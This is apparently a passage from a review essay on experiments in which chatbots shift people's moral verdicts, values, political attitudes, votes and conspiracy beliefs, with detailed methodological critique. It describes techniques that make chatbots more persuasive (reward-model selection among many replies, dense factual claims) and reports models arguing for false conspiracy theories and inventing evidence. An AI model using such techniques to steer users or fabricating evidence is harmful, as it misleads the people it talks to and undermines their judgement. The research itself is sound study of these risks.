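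Even a real shift in these ratings would be only indirect evidence about values, since a participant may simply have come to believe that the manager was under pressure from above. The researchers also chose scenes that an earlier group of volunteers had rated near the middle of the scale and felt only moderately sure about, so the experiment provides little evidence about firmly held convictions.

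### Regression to the mean

The choice of direction creates a more serious problem, regression to the mean. Francis Galton noticed in the nineteenth century that tall parents have children who are, on average, shorter than themselves, and that short parents have children who are taller. An extreme measurement is usually extreme partly by chance, so a second measurement tends to be closer to the average. *Assessing regression to the mean effects in health care initiatives* explains that, without an equivalent comparison group, it is easy to mistake this change for the effect of a programme.

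A quick moral rating reflects partly a person's settled opinion and partly chance, such as their mood or a detail they misread. Suppose that the settled opinion behind 90 ratings is always 5, that people are equally likely to answer 3, 5 or 7 on any given day, and that the chatbot has no effect.

| First answer | Number of ratings | Average second answer | What it looks like |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 30 | 5 | The chatbot raised the ratings by 2 points |
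| 5 | 30 | 5 | No change |
| 7 | 30 | 5 | The chatbot lowered the ratings by 2 points |
| All together | 90 | 5 | No change |

A chatbot that had no effect but always pushed towards the middle would appear to persuade people in both directions. As the last row shows, the steady average in the small-talk control scenes does not rule this out, because high ratings may have fallen while low ones rose. The paper's overall "persuasion index" has the same flaw. It counts any movement in the chatbot's direction as positive for persuaded scenes, but records only whether ratings went up or down for control scenes, so regression to the mean raises the first figure and largely cancels out in the second.

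Teng and colleagues ran a better check in their supplement by splitting the control scenes into those that started above 5 and those that started below it. Neither set of control ratings changed significantly during the five-minute chat, and the persuaded ratings moved significantly more than the control ratings did (*p* = 0.045 for the downward push and 0.008 for the upward one). The immediate shift is therefore probably not just regression to the mean. But part of it may come from thinking about the act for five minutes, which could make people less extreme whatever the chatbot says. A control chat about the same act, with no push in either direction, would have tested this.

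The two-week result is much less secure. Between the end of the chat and the follow-up, control ratings that had started above 5 fell significantly (*p* = 0.005), while the persuaded ratings held steady. Teng and colleagues take this as a sign that the persuasion lasted independently of regression. But the control ratings were falling towards the persuaded ratings, so the gap between them was closing. The paper does not report the decisive test, which would compare the whole change, from first rating to follow-up, in persuaded and control scenes with similar starting points.

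By a rough calculation that assumes an average scene score of about 5.5, regression to the mean alone would lower the high ratings from 7.48 to 6.81 if ratings two weeks apart had a correlation of about 0.66. That is believable for a 13-second judgement. Raising the low ratings from 3.19 to 4.67 would require a correlation of about 0.36, which seems rather low. The upward shift is therefore harder to attribute to regression, though the evidence for it comes from the 26 people.

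Ratings at follow-up did not differ significantly from those right after the chat, so there is no good evidence for the abstract's claim that the effect grew stronger over the two weeks. Tossing a coin to decide which way the chatbot argued would have avoided most of these difficulties, because regression to the mean would then have moved ratings away from the chatbot's position as often as towards it.

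### Rules and consequences

Nobody appears to have published a direct replication as of early December 2026. *Morally Programmed LLMs Reshape Human Morality* (Lyu, Kim and colleagues, 2026) is the nearest independent test, and it did assign the direction at random. It used two chatbots built on OpenAI's GPT-4o. One reasoned from deontology, the view that some acts are wrong whatever good they do, and the other from utilitarianism, the view that the right act is the one that produces the most well-being overall.

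In their first study, 124 people judged 20 moral dilemmas on their own. A week later they discussed all 20 with one of the chatbots and judged them again, and two weeks after that they judged them once more alone. In half of the dilemmas a harmful act brings a large benefit. In the other half a similar act brings much less, so both theories reject it. This makes it possible to separate two inclinations that a single dilemma mixes together:

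- Utilitarian inclination (*U*) is the share of harmful acts a person rejects when the benefit is small, minus the share they reject when it is large.
- Deontological inclination (*D*) is the share they reject when the benefit is large, divided by 1 − *U*.

Someone who rejects 90% of the acts with small benefits and 60% of those with large benefits has a *U* of 0.30 and a *D* of 0.60 / 0.70, or about 0.86.

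After the conversations, the people who had talked to the deontological chatbot scored higher on *D* than the other group, by a standardised effect of 0.90, and those who had talked to the utilitarian one scored higher on *U*, by 0.98. Two weeks later the differences were 0.53 and 0.73, so about 59% and 74% of the effects remained. Regression to the mean cannot explain these differences, because people were assigned to the groups at random and the two groups started out almost identical. But the chatbots pushed the groups towards opposite theories, so the differences overstate how far either chatbot moved people from where they would otherwise have been. A second study, with 274 Americans and a control group that never talked to a chatbot, found effects of 0.77 for the deontological chatbot and 0.67 for the utilitarian one.

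Lyu and colleagues describe the lasting difference as "deep internalization", but the follow-up used the same 20 dilemmas that participants had discussed at length, with about 49 exchanges each on average. Participants may have remembered their verdicts, or the chatbot's arguments about those cases, without adopting a general principle. Also, about a fifth of the 160 people who started did not complete all three rounds.

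The second study offers some evidence of a wider change. After the dilemmas, participants rated 11 proposed policies that the chatbots had never mentioned, such as compulsory organ donation and limits on gun ownership. The rise in deontological inclination was associated with less willingness to vote for each policy, including policies that usually appeal to opposite political camps. Lyu and colleagues suggest that people became more wary of actively approving anything that might be wrong. The utilitarian chatbot had no such effect, perhaps because people who care about consequences can disagree about what the consequences will be. These results are statistical estimates of an indirect effect, and other differences between participants may contribute to them. Participants rated the policies in the same session, so it is unclear whether the wider change lasted.

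### Reasons and deference

A person can change a moral judgement because they find the adviser's reasons convincing or because they defer to the adviser. In *People defer to AI moral advice, but not blindly*, Landes, Francis and Everett (2026) tried to separate the two in three British studies using everyday dilemmas. In one dilemma, someone has promised to sell an old laptop to an uncle for $200 and then finds that it would sell for $300 online.

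In the first study, 189 people read advice written by GPT-4o. Some believed it came from ChatGPT, and others believed it came from a philosopher with a doctorate. People who read selfish advice gave answers about 13 points more selfish, on a 100-point scale, than people who read altruistic advice. The supposed author made no detectable difference to their answers, although participants rated the philosopher as more reliable. In a doctoral dissertation, Wolff also found that AI and human advice had about the same influence on moral choices.

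The second study let 490 people form an opinion of the adviser before it advised them on the dilemma. For half of them, it answered their earlier questions with nonsense, such as recommending interpretive dance and potted plants to someone whose teammates were not doing their share. These participants rated the adviser far lower, but its advice on the dilemma influenced them about as much as it influenced the others.

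In the third study, all 663 participants received a recommendation to take the selfish option. One group also read sensible arguments for it, another read a neutral summary of the dilemma, and a third read absurd arguments, including a prediction by fortune-telling squirrels. The recommendation alone moved answers about 7 points towards the selfish option. Sensible arguments produced no statistically detectable further shift, while absurd ones moved answers 7 points the other way.

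Landes and colleagues conclude that people check whether advice seems good enough and then defer to it. They cite a similar result by Krügel and colleagues, who found that a short justification did not make ChatGPT's advice on a life-and-death dilemma more persuasive. In *Large Language Model Counterarguments in Older Adults* (2026), more than 30% of participants completely reversed a moral judgement after a language model argued against it. The paper suggests that the same habit of deferring may have narrowed any difference between its two kinds of dilemma, but the experiment had no counterarguments from a person for comparison.

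The evidence that good reasons add nothing is not conclusive. The published averages suggest a shift of about 10 points with good reasons and 7 without, and the study may have been too small to detect that difference. The argument for taking an extra $100 is also obvious, so spelling it out gave participants little they had not already thought of. Reasons might matter more when few people would think of the best argument themselves.

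If people change their judgements mainly by deferring to the AI, persuaders may not need Dai's argument generator, because a recommendation that seems competent would produce much of the effect by itself. Participants did show the vigilance that Mercier describes, but only against nonsense. However, deference makes it less likely that anyone's values have changed. A participant who accepts the AI's verdict about the laptop may still care just as much about keeping promises.

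### Chatbots that recommend nothing

Rahman and colleagues removed the recommendation and measured value priorities instead of verdicts. Their 200 American participants completed three rounds in one session. In each round they read a real dilemma from an online advice forum, wrote advice to the person who posted it and completed a third of Schwartz's questionnaire. Each dilemma set personal interests against obligations to other people. One was the job offer in another city. In another, an 18-year-old with a sports scholarship wanted to become a personal trainer, but his stepfather wanted him to study law.

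Only the second round involved AI. Before writing their advice, 150 participants discussed the dilemma with ChatGPT, Claude or Gemini for up to ten minutes. The researchers instructed all three chatbots to act as a "thinking partner", helping people reason without recommending an action or arguing for any value.

The other 50 participants, the control group, read a fixed text of about 350 words on the same screen, under the same "thinking partner" label. The researchers had produced it by asking the same three models to restate the facts and considerations already in the dilemma. This is a much closer comparison than small talk about pets. The control group also read AI-written text, believed that an AI was assisting them and went over the dilemma a second time, so none of these can explain a difference between the groups. A difference could still be due to new considerations, which a chatbot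 could bring up but the fixed text did not, or to time, since the second round took the chat groups about 3.7 minutes longer.

Compared with the control group, people who had talked to a chatbot shifted towards personal focus by 0.31 to 0.43 points on the six-point scale (*d* = 0.37 to 0.51). Nearly all of the shift came from self-enhancement (achievement and power). People did not report caring much less about others. Those who thought more highly of their chatbot did not shift detectably more, so a user's opinion of a chatbot may be a poor guide to its influence.

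This is hard to explain as deference to the chatbots' verdicts, since the chatbots were instructed not to give any. Rahman and colleagues suspect that commercial models share a Western emphasis on personal achievement, which affects what they bring up even when they take no side. The three companies' chatbots moved people in much the same direction, which fits this explanation but does not establish it.

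The third round had a new dilemma and no AI. By its end, a few minutes later, the chat groups differed from the control group by between −0.06 and +0.08 points, too little to distinguish from zero. About two thirds of the gap closed because the chat groups moved back, and the rest because the control group also drifted towards personal focus. The chat groups had therefore not fully returned to their starting point.

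### Using values and changing them

Persuaders can also present a position in terms of values the listener already holds, without trying to change those values. This is called moral reframing. In *Can AI Help Reduce Prejudice?*, Crabtree, Holbein and colleagues (2026) automated it in a November 2024 experiment with 2,877 American adults. Participants first filled in a questionnaire on how much care, fairness, loyalty, authority and purity matter in their moral judgements. For the treatment group, GPT-4o received each participant's scores and argued for transgender rights over about six exchanges. It could tell someone who valued loyalty about families who had stood by a transgender child, or someone who valued authority about the positions of medical associations. The control group had no conversation.

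Support rose by 0.09 to 0.29 standard deviations, depending on the measure. Agreement with statements about equal rights rose least. Warmth towards transgender people rose by about 4 to 5 points on a 0-to-100 scale. People also became more willing to sign a petition or speak up.

These are changes in attitudes and intentions. The chatbot treated people's priorities, such as fairness and purity, as fixed and argued that they supported transgender rights. A person persuaded in this way could keep the same values but change their view of what follows from them. By contrast, in the affirmative action experiment that Hanel and colleagues describe, an attack on the value of equality itself changed people's attitudes towards the policy.

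The line between reframing an issue and changing someone's values is not always sharp. If someone who has always believed in equal treatment starts to think that it covers a group they had left out, we could say either that they applied an old value correctly or that they acquired a somewhat different one. The distinction matters for Dai's worry because people can check reframing against standards they already hold. Reframing can still mislead them, since a persuader may pick whichever value leads to the desired conclusion.

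GPT-4o was not very good at reframing arguments to fit each participant's moral priorities. It relied most on fairness in roughly nine out of ten conversations, whatever the participant's priorities were. It used both of a person's two most important moral foundations in 36% of conversations and neither in 16%. Closer matches were associated with larger immediate gains in warmth, but the researchers did not assign the matches at random or include a group that received a generic argument. Any friendly conversation about transgender rights might therefore have produced these gains.

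Dropout is another reason to doubt the results. During the first session, 12.2% of the people assigned to the chatbot left, compared with 1.5% of the control group. If those who left mostly disliked the message, the remaining group would look more sympathetic even if the chatbot had persuaded nobody. When Crabtree and colleagues made worst-case assumptions about the missing participants, only the effect on intentions to act stayed above zero.

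A week later, 1,155 people answered again. In the most heavily adjusted analysis, the effect on warmth had fallen from 3.9 points to 1.7 and the effect on intentions from 0.23 to 0.04, and neither was statistically distinguishable from zero. The estimate for agreement with equal rights barely changed, from 0.088 to 0.087, but it was no longer significant with fewer than half of the participants left. This effect, the smallest of the three, may have lasted, but the experiment was too small to confirm it.

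### How long a change lasts

A shift that disappears within minutes probably reflects only which values a person was thinking about at the time, so persistence is part of the evidence that a value has changed.

The experiments seem to disagree about how long the effects last, but they measured different things. The effects that lasted two weeks, in Hong Kong and in the first study by Lyu and colleagues, were changes in people's verdicts on the same cases they had discussed with the chatbot. Someone who remembers deciding that the manager's behaviour was not so bad may repeat that answer. The shift that vanished within one session was in general priorities, measured after a new dilemma. Rahman and colleagues draw this distinction when they discuss the Hong Kong study. Political persuasion can also fade sharply. In *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (2026), the effect of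 AI fell from 12.9 percentage points right after the conversation to 1.9 when the researchers contacted people again.

Together, the experiments give good evidence that a short conversation can change moral verdicts, and reasonable evidence that it can briefly change which values people put first. None of them shows a chatbot causing a lasting change in general value priorities, partly because researchers have not tried very hard to produce one. The chatbots in the American study were not meant to influence anyone's values. By contrast, Arieli and colleagues designed their half-hour exercise on kindness to do so, and its effect was still present after four weeks. In a stronger test, a chatbot would argue for a randomly chosen value, and some weeks later participants would complete the full questionnaire and respond to dilemmas the chatbot had never discussed.

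Someone who asks a chatbot for help with each dilemma as it comes up would make every decision before a short-lived effect wore off. None of these experiments followed people through weeks of repeated use, so it is unknown whether such shifts would add up or people would get used to them.

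## A British study of what makes chatbots persuasive

Dai's argument depends on software being able to make a convincing case for almost any conclusion. There is much more evidence on this for political attitudes than for values. The largest study is *The levers of political persuasion with conversational AI* by Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, published in *Science* in December 2025. Working with the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that studies risks from AI, they had 19 language models argue for positions on 707 political issues. Their three experiments involved 42,357 people, some of whom took part more than once, which brought the participant count to 76,977.

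The "levers" in the title are ways someone might try to make a chatbot more persuasive, such as using a bigger model or giving it data about the listener. The study measured attitudes to policies, so it can show what makes a chatbot persuasive but not whether anyone's values changed.

### From the first rating to the last

The researchers recruited British adults through Prolific, a website that pays people to take part in studies. Each person first wrote a few sentences about what they would change in the world. Hoping for the end of malaria was acceptable, but GPT-4 screened out incoherent answers such as "i love dogs and cats".

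Participants then received a policy at random, such as cutting the UK's carbon emissions to zero by 2050 even if food, fuel and housing cost more. They answered three questions on scales from 0 to 100: how much they supported the policy, whether it was a bad idea and whether it would have good consequences. Their attitude score was the average of the three answers, with the "bad idea" answer reversed. They also explained their view in their own words.

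Participants then had a text conversation with a chatbot. The chatbot was instructed to persuade them to support the policy, or to strengthen their support if they already agreed, without revealing this goal. Participants could leave after two exchanges and still receive their fee, but they stayed for seven on average, or about nine minutes. They then answered the same three questions again, gave reasons for any change and rated the conversation. At the end, they were told in a note that an AI had been trying to persuade them.

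Most of the control group chatted with an AI about something non-political, such as dogs or working from home, and a few read a non-political text. A chatbot's effect is the difference between the final attitudes of the people it tried to persuade and those of the control group. This difference is measured in points on the 0-to-100 scale, not as the percentage of people who changed their minds.

Regression to the mean complicates the Hong Kong results but not these, because the direction of the argument did not depend on the participant's first rating. But the control chats share a weakness with the Hong Kong small talk, since the control group did not spend nine minutes thinking about the policy. This could inflate the total effects, but it does not affect comparisons between models or instructions, because everyone in those comparisons discussed the policy.

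### The size of each lever

The average persuasive conversation moved attitudes by 9.4 points. The table gives what each lever added.

| Lever | Comparison | Gain in points |
|---|---|---|
| Format | Conversation instead of a 200-word message | 2.9 (GPT-4o), 3.6 (GPT-4.5) |
| Model scale | Ten times as much computation in initial training | 1.6 |
| Post-training | Imitating successful conversations (open models) | 0.3, not distinguishable from zero |
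| Post-training | Sending the most promising of several replies | 2.3 (open models), 0.6 (commercial models) |
| Instructions | "Use facts and evidence" instead of "be persuasive" | 2.3 |
| Personalisation | Giving the model data about the listener | 0.4 |

Larger models were more persuasive when the researchers had given them all the same post-training. Among commercial models, which each company post-trains in its own way, size and persuasiveness were not reliably linked. Two versions of GPT-4o, from August 2024 and March 2025, differed by 3.5 points in persuasiveness although they were thought to be the same size. The researchers estimated that a hundredfold increase in computation would add only 3.2 points.

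The more successful kind of post-training used a second model, called a reward model, trained on 56,283 earlier conversations to predict how persuasive a reply would be. At each turn the chatbot wrote at least twelve possible replies, and the listener saw only the one that the reward model scored highest. In the third experiment the reward model chose from twenty replies, which is almost exactly the attack that Dai described to Christiano. This made the commercial models in that experiment only 0.8 points more persuasive. One possible reason is that a commercial model's twenty replies tend to be similar, which leaves little to choose from. The researchers expect a bigger gain if the candidate replies use different persuasion strategies.

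With the reward model's help, a version of Llama small enough to run on a laptop became at least as persuasive as the August 2024 version of GPT-4o. A campaign may therefore not need a large AI company's model, and if it used a different one, the company's safeguards would not stop it.

Personalisation had the smallest effect of the techniques that worked. The researchers tried putting the participant's initial rating and reasons into the chatbot's instructions, training models on conversations that came with personal details, and giving the reward model such details. None of these methods added more than one point. On British policy questions, the audience description that Dai's imagined system requires seems to add little persuasion.

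This result calls for caution for two reasons. Even the chatbots without personal data could read and respond to what the participant typed, so the comparison measures only the effect of extra data. That data also consisted only of things like age, party and a paragraph of reasons. Barnes's companion would have months of conversation to draw on, and nobody in this study had a relationship with the chatbot.

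The advantage of conversation over a written message was large at first but nearly disappeared within a month. In the first experiment, GPT-4o's conversations moved attitudes by 8.8 points and its 200-word messages by 6.1. A month later the effects were 3.2 and 3.0, so 36% of the conversations' effect remained, compared with about half of the messages'. In a second set of conversations with GPT-4o, 42% remained. A lasting shift of three points from a nine-minute text conversation is still substantial, but a campaign seeking lasting change might do about as well with a short written message.

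### Why facts worked best

Each chatbot received one of eight instructions. The basic one was simply to be as persuasive as it could. Others were to tell stories, to stress what most people think, to connect the policy to the listener's moral values (moral reframing), or to draw out the listener's views before arguing (deep canvassing, a technique from door-to-door campaigning). Another was to lead with evidence, especially facts the listener was unlikely to know. This instruction moved attitudes by 10.6 points, compared with 8.3 for the basic one. Moral reframing and deep canvassing did worse than the basic instruction.

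The researchers then counted the checkable claims in each conversation. Across the instructions, each additional claim was associated with about 0.3 points more persuasion. The March 2025 version of GPT-4o made more than 25 claims per conversation when told to use information and fewer than 10 otherwise. Differences in the number of claims accounted for 44% of the variation in persuasiveness across all conditions and 75% among commercial models.

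Much of the same team later tested this explanation in *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*. Unrestricted models wrote 294 words per reply almost instantly and made about 37 claims per conversation. When the researchers held them to roughly the length and speed of a human debater, the models made about 12 claims and their persuasive effect fell by 4.2 points. Participants' ratings of how much they had learned and of the strength of the arguments each fell by about 12 points, while their sense of being understood fell by about 7. This fits the explanation but does not prove it, because the limit also made the replies shorter and slower.

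*Benchmarking Political Persuasion Risks Across Frontier Large Language Models* (Chen, Kalla and Le, 2026), however, found that the same information instruction gave newer models no overall advantage over being asked to persuade. The models talked with Americans about the minimum wage and about college tuition for illegal immigrants. The instruction helped Claude slightly, but GPT-5 persuaded 11% of participants with it and 20% without it, after subtracting the change in a comparison group. Conversations with more sources and numbers were no more persuasive. Conversations that urged the participant to do something, such as signing a petition, were more persuasive, but this is weak evidence about what persuades, because chatbots may suggest a petition mainly to people who already seem to agree. The safest conclusion is that giving many facts is a strong method for many models, but that telling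 a model to do so is not always the best way to make it persuasive.

In the British study, personal data added little to the chatbots' persuasiveness, and the techniques that rely most on psychology worked less well than presenting many facts. These results count against the popular picture of persuasive AI as a manipulator that studies a person's psychology and finds their weak spots. Offering evidence also looks like the opposite of bypassing someone's judgement.

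That depends, though, on why making many claims persuades people. Each claim might add a little support, or a longer list might be more likely to include the one fact that matters to the listener. In both cases the listener is weighing reasons. But people might also take the number of claims as a sign that the case is strong, without assessing any of them. The experiments can't distinguish these explanations. And on Klenk's account, it is still manipulative to choose whichever of twenty replies is expected to persuade the listener most.

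The result also applies only to language models' use of these techniques. A story from a neighbour on the doorstep may work much better than one from a chatbot.

### Persuasiveness and accuracy

GPT-4o extracted 466,769 checkable claims from the conversations, and a version of it with web search rated each from 0 (completely inaccurate) to 100 (completely accurate). Two professional fact-checkers also rated the accuracy of 198 of the messages, and their ratings had a correlation of 0.84 with the AI's. The average claim scored 77, and 81% of claims scored above 50, the threshold for counting as accurate.

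The most persuasive settings were usually less accurate. The information instruction lowered the share of the March 2025 GPT-4o's claims that were accurate from 78% to 62%. That version was also about 12.5 percentage points less accurate overall than the August 2024 one. Choosing replies with the reward model made the open models about two percentage points less accurate. Training them to imitate successful conversations raised their accuracy by almost five points but did not make them more persuasive.

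False claims did not seem to make the chatbots more persuasive. Among conversations with the same total number of claims, those with more false ones were no more effective. The researchers also told one Llama model to make up evidence whenever that would help, and it became no more persuasive. This was a weak test, because the share of false claims rose by only 2.5 percentage points. Still, the results suggest that falsehoods are mostly a by-product of asking a model for 25 facts, because it runs short of good ones.

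Hackenburg and colleagues estimated what would happen if a campaign tried many chatbots and kept the most persuasive one. They used patterns in their data to pick out the 500 conversations with the most promising combination of settings. These conversations moved attitudes by 15.9 points, and by 26.1 points among people who had started out opposed. They contained 22.5 claims each instead of the usual 5.6, and 30% of the claims were inaccurate instead of the usual 16%. That is nearly seven inaccurate claims per conversation, compared with about one normally.

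Nobody in the campaign would have to decide to lie. The campaign could perhaps keep most of the effect using only true claims, but if it measures nothing except persuasion, it has no reason to check. Its audience would not force it to check either, because in the later experiments with debaters, people's sense that their partner had made things up was almost unrelated to how much of what the partner said was false (a correlation of 0.05). If several campaigns did this, voters would hear more false claims from every side and have trouble identifying them.

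### Arguing for false conclusions

Evidence from a chatbot had already shifted people's beliefs on a harder topic, conspiracy theories. In *Durably reducing conspiracy beliefs through dialogues with AI* (Costello, Pennycook and Rand, 2024), people discussed a conspiracy theory with a chatbot that argued against it. Their belief in the theory fell, and the effect was still present two months later. Many found this hopeful because it suggested that people respond to good evidence even about beliefs they hold firmly, but it left open whether they would respond just as well to bad evidence.

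*AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained* (Costello, Pelrine and colleagues, 2026) tested this with 3,996 Americans. Each participant named a conspiracy theory they were unsure about and was randomly assigned a chatbot that argued for or against it. A fact-check rated 91% of the theories as false. The first three experiments used versions of GPT-4o and measured belief on a scale from 0 to 100.

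| Version of GPT-4o | Change when arguing for the theory | Change when arguing against it |
|---|---|---|
| Safeguards removed | +13.6 | −12.1 |
| Standard | +11.9 | −12.9 |
| Standard, told to use only accurate claims | +4.6 | −11.0 |

This comes close to testing what kind of vigilance people have, because equally skilled persuaders argued for right and wrong answers. With the first two versions, the chatbot was as persuasive on average when it argued for wrong answers as when it argued for right ones. People also rated its arguments as stronger when it was promoting the theory. So Dai's premise that the software succeeds nearly as often with wrong conclusions as with right ones holds here, at least for people who had not made up their minds.

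The true side did have an advantage among the largest changes of mind. With safeguards removed, 16% of people moved at least 40 points when the chatbot argued against the theory, compared with 7% when it argued in favour. If we count the arguments against the theory as the true side, the likelihood ratio is about 2.3. A change that large is therefore some evidence that the argument was sound, though a modest change is hardly any evidence.

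Instructing the model to use only accurate claims cut the effect of arguing for the theories by nearly two thirds. In about 15% of those conversations, the model did not argue for the theory at all, and often ended up arguing against it. Even when it followed its instructions, it had less effect than the standard version. So accuracy mattered here, though it had seemed to matter little to how persuasive British political arguments were. This is likely because both sides of most policy questions have plenty of true facts to use, while few true facts support a theory such as the government controlling people with aircraft trails.

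Even so, the restricted chatbot raised belief by 4.6 points. It could pick suggestive facts and leave out the context, like the recruiter who never mentions that half of last year's staff quit. Checking each claim separately would not catch this.

The fourth experiment used newer models and explicitly allowed them to invent evidence. Claude Opus 4.6, Gemini 3 Pro and Grok 4 raised belief in the theory by 16 to 23 points. GPT-5.2 mostly argued against the theory whatever its instructions, and belief fell by 14 points. Developers therefore have some control over whether their models will argue for any conclusion.

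Participants in that experiment also wrote a social media post about their theory before and after the chat and said how likely they would be to share it. The share who would publish a post supporting the theory fell by 24 percentage points after a chatbot argued against it, but rose by less than 9 points with any model that argued for it. Although nobody actually published these posts, people seem more careful about what they tell others than about what they privately come to believe, which would give public discussion some protection that individuals lack.

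### Petitions and donations

People who report a change of attitude on a scale may never act on it. In *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions*, Hackenburg, Hewitt and colleagues (2026) asked 14,779 British adults to sign real petitions on subjects such as nuclear weapons, facial recognition and the treatment of mother pigs. Participants counted as having signed only if they entered their name and email address and submitted them to the organisation behind the petition. A control group talked with an AI about a neutral topic, such as recycling, before getting the same opportunity to sign.

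In the first experiment, people whom the chatbot had tried to persuade were 12.8 percentage points more likely to sign the petition, and they gave about 8 pence more of their bonus to the organisation. In the second, they were 19.7 percentage points more likely to sign, but the effect on support for the petition was modest by comparison, at 0.15 standard deviations.

The methods that changed attitudes most were not the ones that produced the most signatures. The correlation between the two effects was 0.05 across 15 combinations of model and instructions in the first experiment, and 0.18 across eight strategies in the second. Giving information about the issue was among the best strategies for changing attitudes and the worst for getting signatures, though it still raised signing by 16.2 points. Helping people plan when and how they would act raised signing by 21.2 points, and letting the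 chatbot combine all the strategies raised it by 23.7.

These correlations compare strategies, not individuals, so people whose attitudes changed may still have been more likely to sign. With only eight strategies, a correlation would have to be about 0.7 to be distinguishable from chance, and the strategies produced fairly similar numbers of signatures, which left little variation for attitudes to predict. The finding that information is a poor way to get signatures is better supported, because the study assigned people to strategies at random.

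Attitudes changed mostly among people who did not already support the petition, while the extra signatures came mostly from people who did. The chatbot got sympathisers to act, which campaigners call mobilisation. Someone who has always disliked factory farming and finally signs a petition about pigs has not changed their values or even their opinion. This is reassuring about values but less so about public discussion, since an organisation could collect many more signatures without convincing anyone new.

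The effects on people's actions may not last. The team that tested debaters also compared AI with professional fundraisers. Claude Opus 4.6 increased donations to Save the Children by 21 pence out of a £1 bonus, while the fundraisers increased them by 7 pence. About four and a half months later, neither had a detectable effect on a new decision to donate.

### Paid participants, newer models and opposing chatbots

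These participants had all agreed to take part in a paid study and set aside time for it, and a screening question had removed many who would not engage. Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues think the need for attention may be the main limit on AI persuasion outside experiments, because few people will choose to spend nine minutes reading dense political arguments from a chatbot. Most of the figures are therefore best read as estimates of how persuasive chatbots are once people are paying attention. They are more realistic for people who choose to ask a chatbot about politics.

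The models in the British study are now out of date, but newer ones have been at least as persuasive. Chen and colleagues found that models from 2025 raised support for cheaper tuition for illegal immigrants by 20 percentage points, compared with 14 for a campaign video, although the video lasted a minute at most and the conversation had a median of seven turns. In the experiments with debaters, which included GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6, AI beat 56 elite debaters by 4.6 points, even though the debaters had chosen the issues and prepared for about eight hours. The size of each factor's effect may have changed with the newer models, as the mixed results from instructing models to use information suggest.

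A more serious limit is that only one side had a chatbot. In an election or a public debate, opponents would have them too, and the chatbots' effects might largely cancel out. There seems to be no published experiment in which two AIs argue opposite sides to the same person. The closest is *Divergent Paths to Depolarization* (2026), in which some participants defended their own view against an AI that took the other side. They still moved towards the AI's position and thought better of people who disagreed with them, although some of this goodwill had faded by the next session.

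The conspiracy experiments offer another hint, because a second chatbot corrected the first one's false claims at the end. In the version with safeguards removed, belief rose by 13.6 points and the correction then lowered it by 19.2, leaving people more sceptical than when they started. But they had just learned that the first chatbot had misled them, and the second had the facts and spoke last. A fairer test would give the two chatbots equal time, decide at random which goes last, and not tell participants which one to believe.

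## Election experiments and the 2026 American campaign

Voters usually know more about the main candidates in a national election than about a policy a researcher has just assigned to them, so their views of the candidates should be harder for a chatbot to change. Lin, Czarnek and colleagues tested this in three countries in *Persuading voters using human–artificial intelligence dialogues* (*Nature*, December 2025). Their chatbots argued for Kamala Harris or Donald Trump with 2,306 Americans, for Mark Carney or Pierre Poilievre with 1,530 Canadians, and for Rafał Trzaskowski or Karol Nawrocki with 2,118 Poles.

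### Three elections and a ballot question

Participants first rated their preference between two candidates on a scale from 0 (for one) to 100 (for the other), and said how likely they were to vote and for whom. They then exchanged a few messages with a chatbot that backed a randomly chosen candidate, and answered the questions again. In the American experiment this took about eight minutes. The chatbots had instructions to be respectful and factual. According to Nature Asia's *Artificial intelligence* (2025), participants knew that the AI would try to persuade them.

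Waldron (2026) reports in *AI chatbots can effectively sway voters* that the pro-Harris chatbot moved likely Trump voters 3.9 points towards Harris, and the pro-Trump chatbot moved likely Harris voters 1.51 points towards Trump. The shifts were about 10 points in Canada and Poland. Smithsonian magazine's *Can Chatting With an AI Bot Shift Our Political Beliefs* puts the pro-Trump chatbot's effect at more than two points. The figures may differ because some compare people before and after the chat and others compare the two chatbots.

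The safest comparison between countries uses the gap between people who had talked to opposing chatbots.

| Country | Gap in candidate preference (points out of 100) | Gap in voting intention (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|
| United States | 2.9 | 3.1 for Harris, 2.2 for Trump |
| Canada | 10.0 | 8.4 for Carney, 9.8 for Poilievre |
| Poland | 9.9 | 9.5 for Trzaskowski, 6.3 for Nawrocki |

None of the three experiments had a control group without a persuasive chatbot. The two chatbots argued for opposing candidates, so if they were equally effective, each moved people by half the gap, or about 1.4 points in the United States and 5 in the other two countries. The effect may have been smaller in the United States because Americans had known Trump for years, while Carney and Nawrocki had never held elected office before 2025. When the researchers told the chatbots not to use facts, the gap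 fell to about 4 points in Canada and 2 in Poland.

David Rand of Cornell University, a senior author, told AFP that about one in 25 Americans and one in ten Canadians and Poles changed their voting intention. He added in the interview, carried by Free Malaysia Today, that intentions are not votes. The Spokesman-Review reports the same figures as the share of people who went from not supporting the chatbot's candidate to supporting them. The paper's supplement gives smaller figures for the United States, where the share of all participants intending to vote for the chatbot's candidate rose by 2.1 percentage points for Harris and 1.4 for Trump. The figures roughly agree if "one in 25" counts only people who did not already back the candidate, who made up about half of the sample.

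The American chatbots also made their own candidate's supporters more eager to vote. Supporters who had talked to a chatbot backing their candidate rated their chance of voting about 2 points higher than those who had talked to one backing the opponent. The difference was 4 to 5 points among supporters who had not been certain to vote at the start. In Canada the effect was too small to detect, and in Poland only the pro-Trzaskowski chatbot produced it.

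The largest shifts came from a smaller experiment on a Massachusetts ballot question about legalising psychedelic drugs. Among the 193 people without a strong view, support for the measure differed by 23 points between those who talked to a chatbot arguing for it and those who talked to one arguing against it. Their opinions about legalising drugs in general, which was not on the ballot, differed by 9 points. Opinions about cannabis hardly moved, presumably because people had already made up their minds. A general view about drugs is closer to a value than a preference between candidates is, so this is weak evidence that arguing about one proposal can shift broader views. But participants answered all the questions in one session, so the broader shift may not have lasted.

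### A month later

Rand told AFP that about a third of the American effect remained after a month. Lin and colleagues calculated that figure indirectly, by comparing how far each person had moved right after the chat with how far that person still was from their starting point more than a month later. For each point of immediate movement, about 0.34 points remained. If the 16% who skipped the follow-up had all gone back to their original views, the figure would be 0.25.

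This method can find persistence where there is none, because of the same chance variation that causes regression to the mean. Suppose a voter's settled preference is 60, but they carelessly answer 56 before the chat. The chat has no effect, and they answer 60 afterwards and again a month later. The calculation counts this as a 4-point shift that lasted completely. Lin and colleagues adjusted for the first answer, but that does not fully solve the problem, because the second answer still contains information about the voter's settled preference that the first one missed.

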